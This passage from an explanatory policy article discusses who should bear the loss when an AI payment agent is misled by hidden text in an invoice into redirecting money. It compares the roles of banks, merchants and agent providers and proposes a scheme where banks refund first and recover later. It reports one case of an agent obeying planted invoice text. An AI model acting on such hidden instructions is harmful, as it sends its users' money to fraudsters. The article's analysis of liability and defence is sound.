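| The recipient's bank | Closing fraudsters' accounts sooner | It never sees the invoice or the user's instruction |
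| The merchant | Recognising agents, clearer orders | An honest shop pays for a mistake it couldn't see |
| The agent's provider | Resistance to hidden text, checks before payment | Agents cost more, and small providers may be unable to pay |

Banks and technology companies both have reasons to prefer that users bear the loss. Stripe's Link already holds its users responsible for their agents' mistaken purchases. RUSI reports that in October JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned customers about "rogue agents" and urged them to understand the risk of a "liability transfer". Regulators are now looking more closely at banks' liability policies on agents, including whether those policies are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

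The case for making users bear the loss is strongest when it results from a decision that only they control. If banks refunded every bad payment in full, a firm using an agent would have less reason to keep its supplier records up to date. Britain's £100 deduction from refunds for authorised push payment (APP) fraud is a modest way to preserve that incentive.

But the firm can't make its agent's model better at ignoring hidden text. The provider can, and it will have a financial reason to do so when

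*s* × *L* > *c*

where *s* is the provider's share of losses, *L* is the total loss that a better defence would prevent, and *c* is the cost of that defence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider could spend £1 million a year to prevent £2 million of redirected payments. If it bears all the losses, the defence saves it £1 million a year after costs. If it shares them equally with the user and the bank, it saves only about £670,000 in losses, so the defence isn't worth buying. An equal split may look fair and still leave the most useful improvement undone.

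Competition could supply some of the missing incentive if customers could tell which agents were safer. But a small firm has little chance of judging this, because the same agent can resist one attack and fail to resist another.

GLEIF (2026) argues that existing law can already allocate liability, but that practical proof of what the user authorised the agent to do is missing. GLEIF oversees a global system of identifiers for organisations, so its work would become more valuable if payment companies accepted this view. Better proof would help when a firm and its bank disagree about which payees the firm allowed. It wouldn't settle Abbasova's case, where the parties could agree that the firm authorised invoices under £1,000 and that hidden text misled the agent, but still disagree about who should bear the loss.

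For small payments, there is a good argument for having the user's bank refund the money first and then recover a share from whoever failed to prevent the fraud. The firm would get its £940 back without suing a software company, and the bank could pursue the provider over thousands of similar cases at once. British banks already divide the cost of APP fraud among themselves, and the EU's planned rule on online platforms would let banks recover some refunds from technology companies.

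The bank would need a legal right to recover the money from the agent's provider, because the two may have no contract. It would also need to know which agent made the payment, which it can't tell if the agent logged in with the customer's password. Without both, banks would bear losses from software they neither chose nor tested, and would have a strong reason to keep agents out of their customers' accounts.
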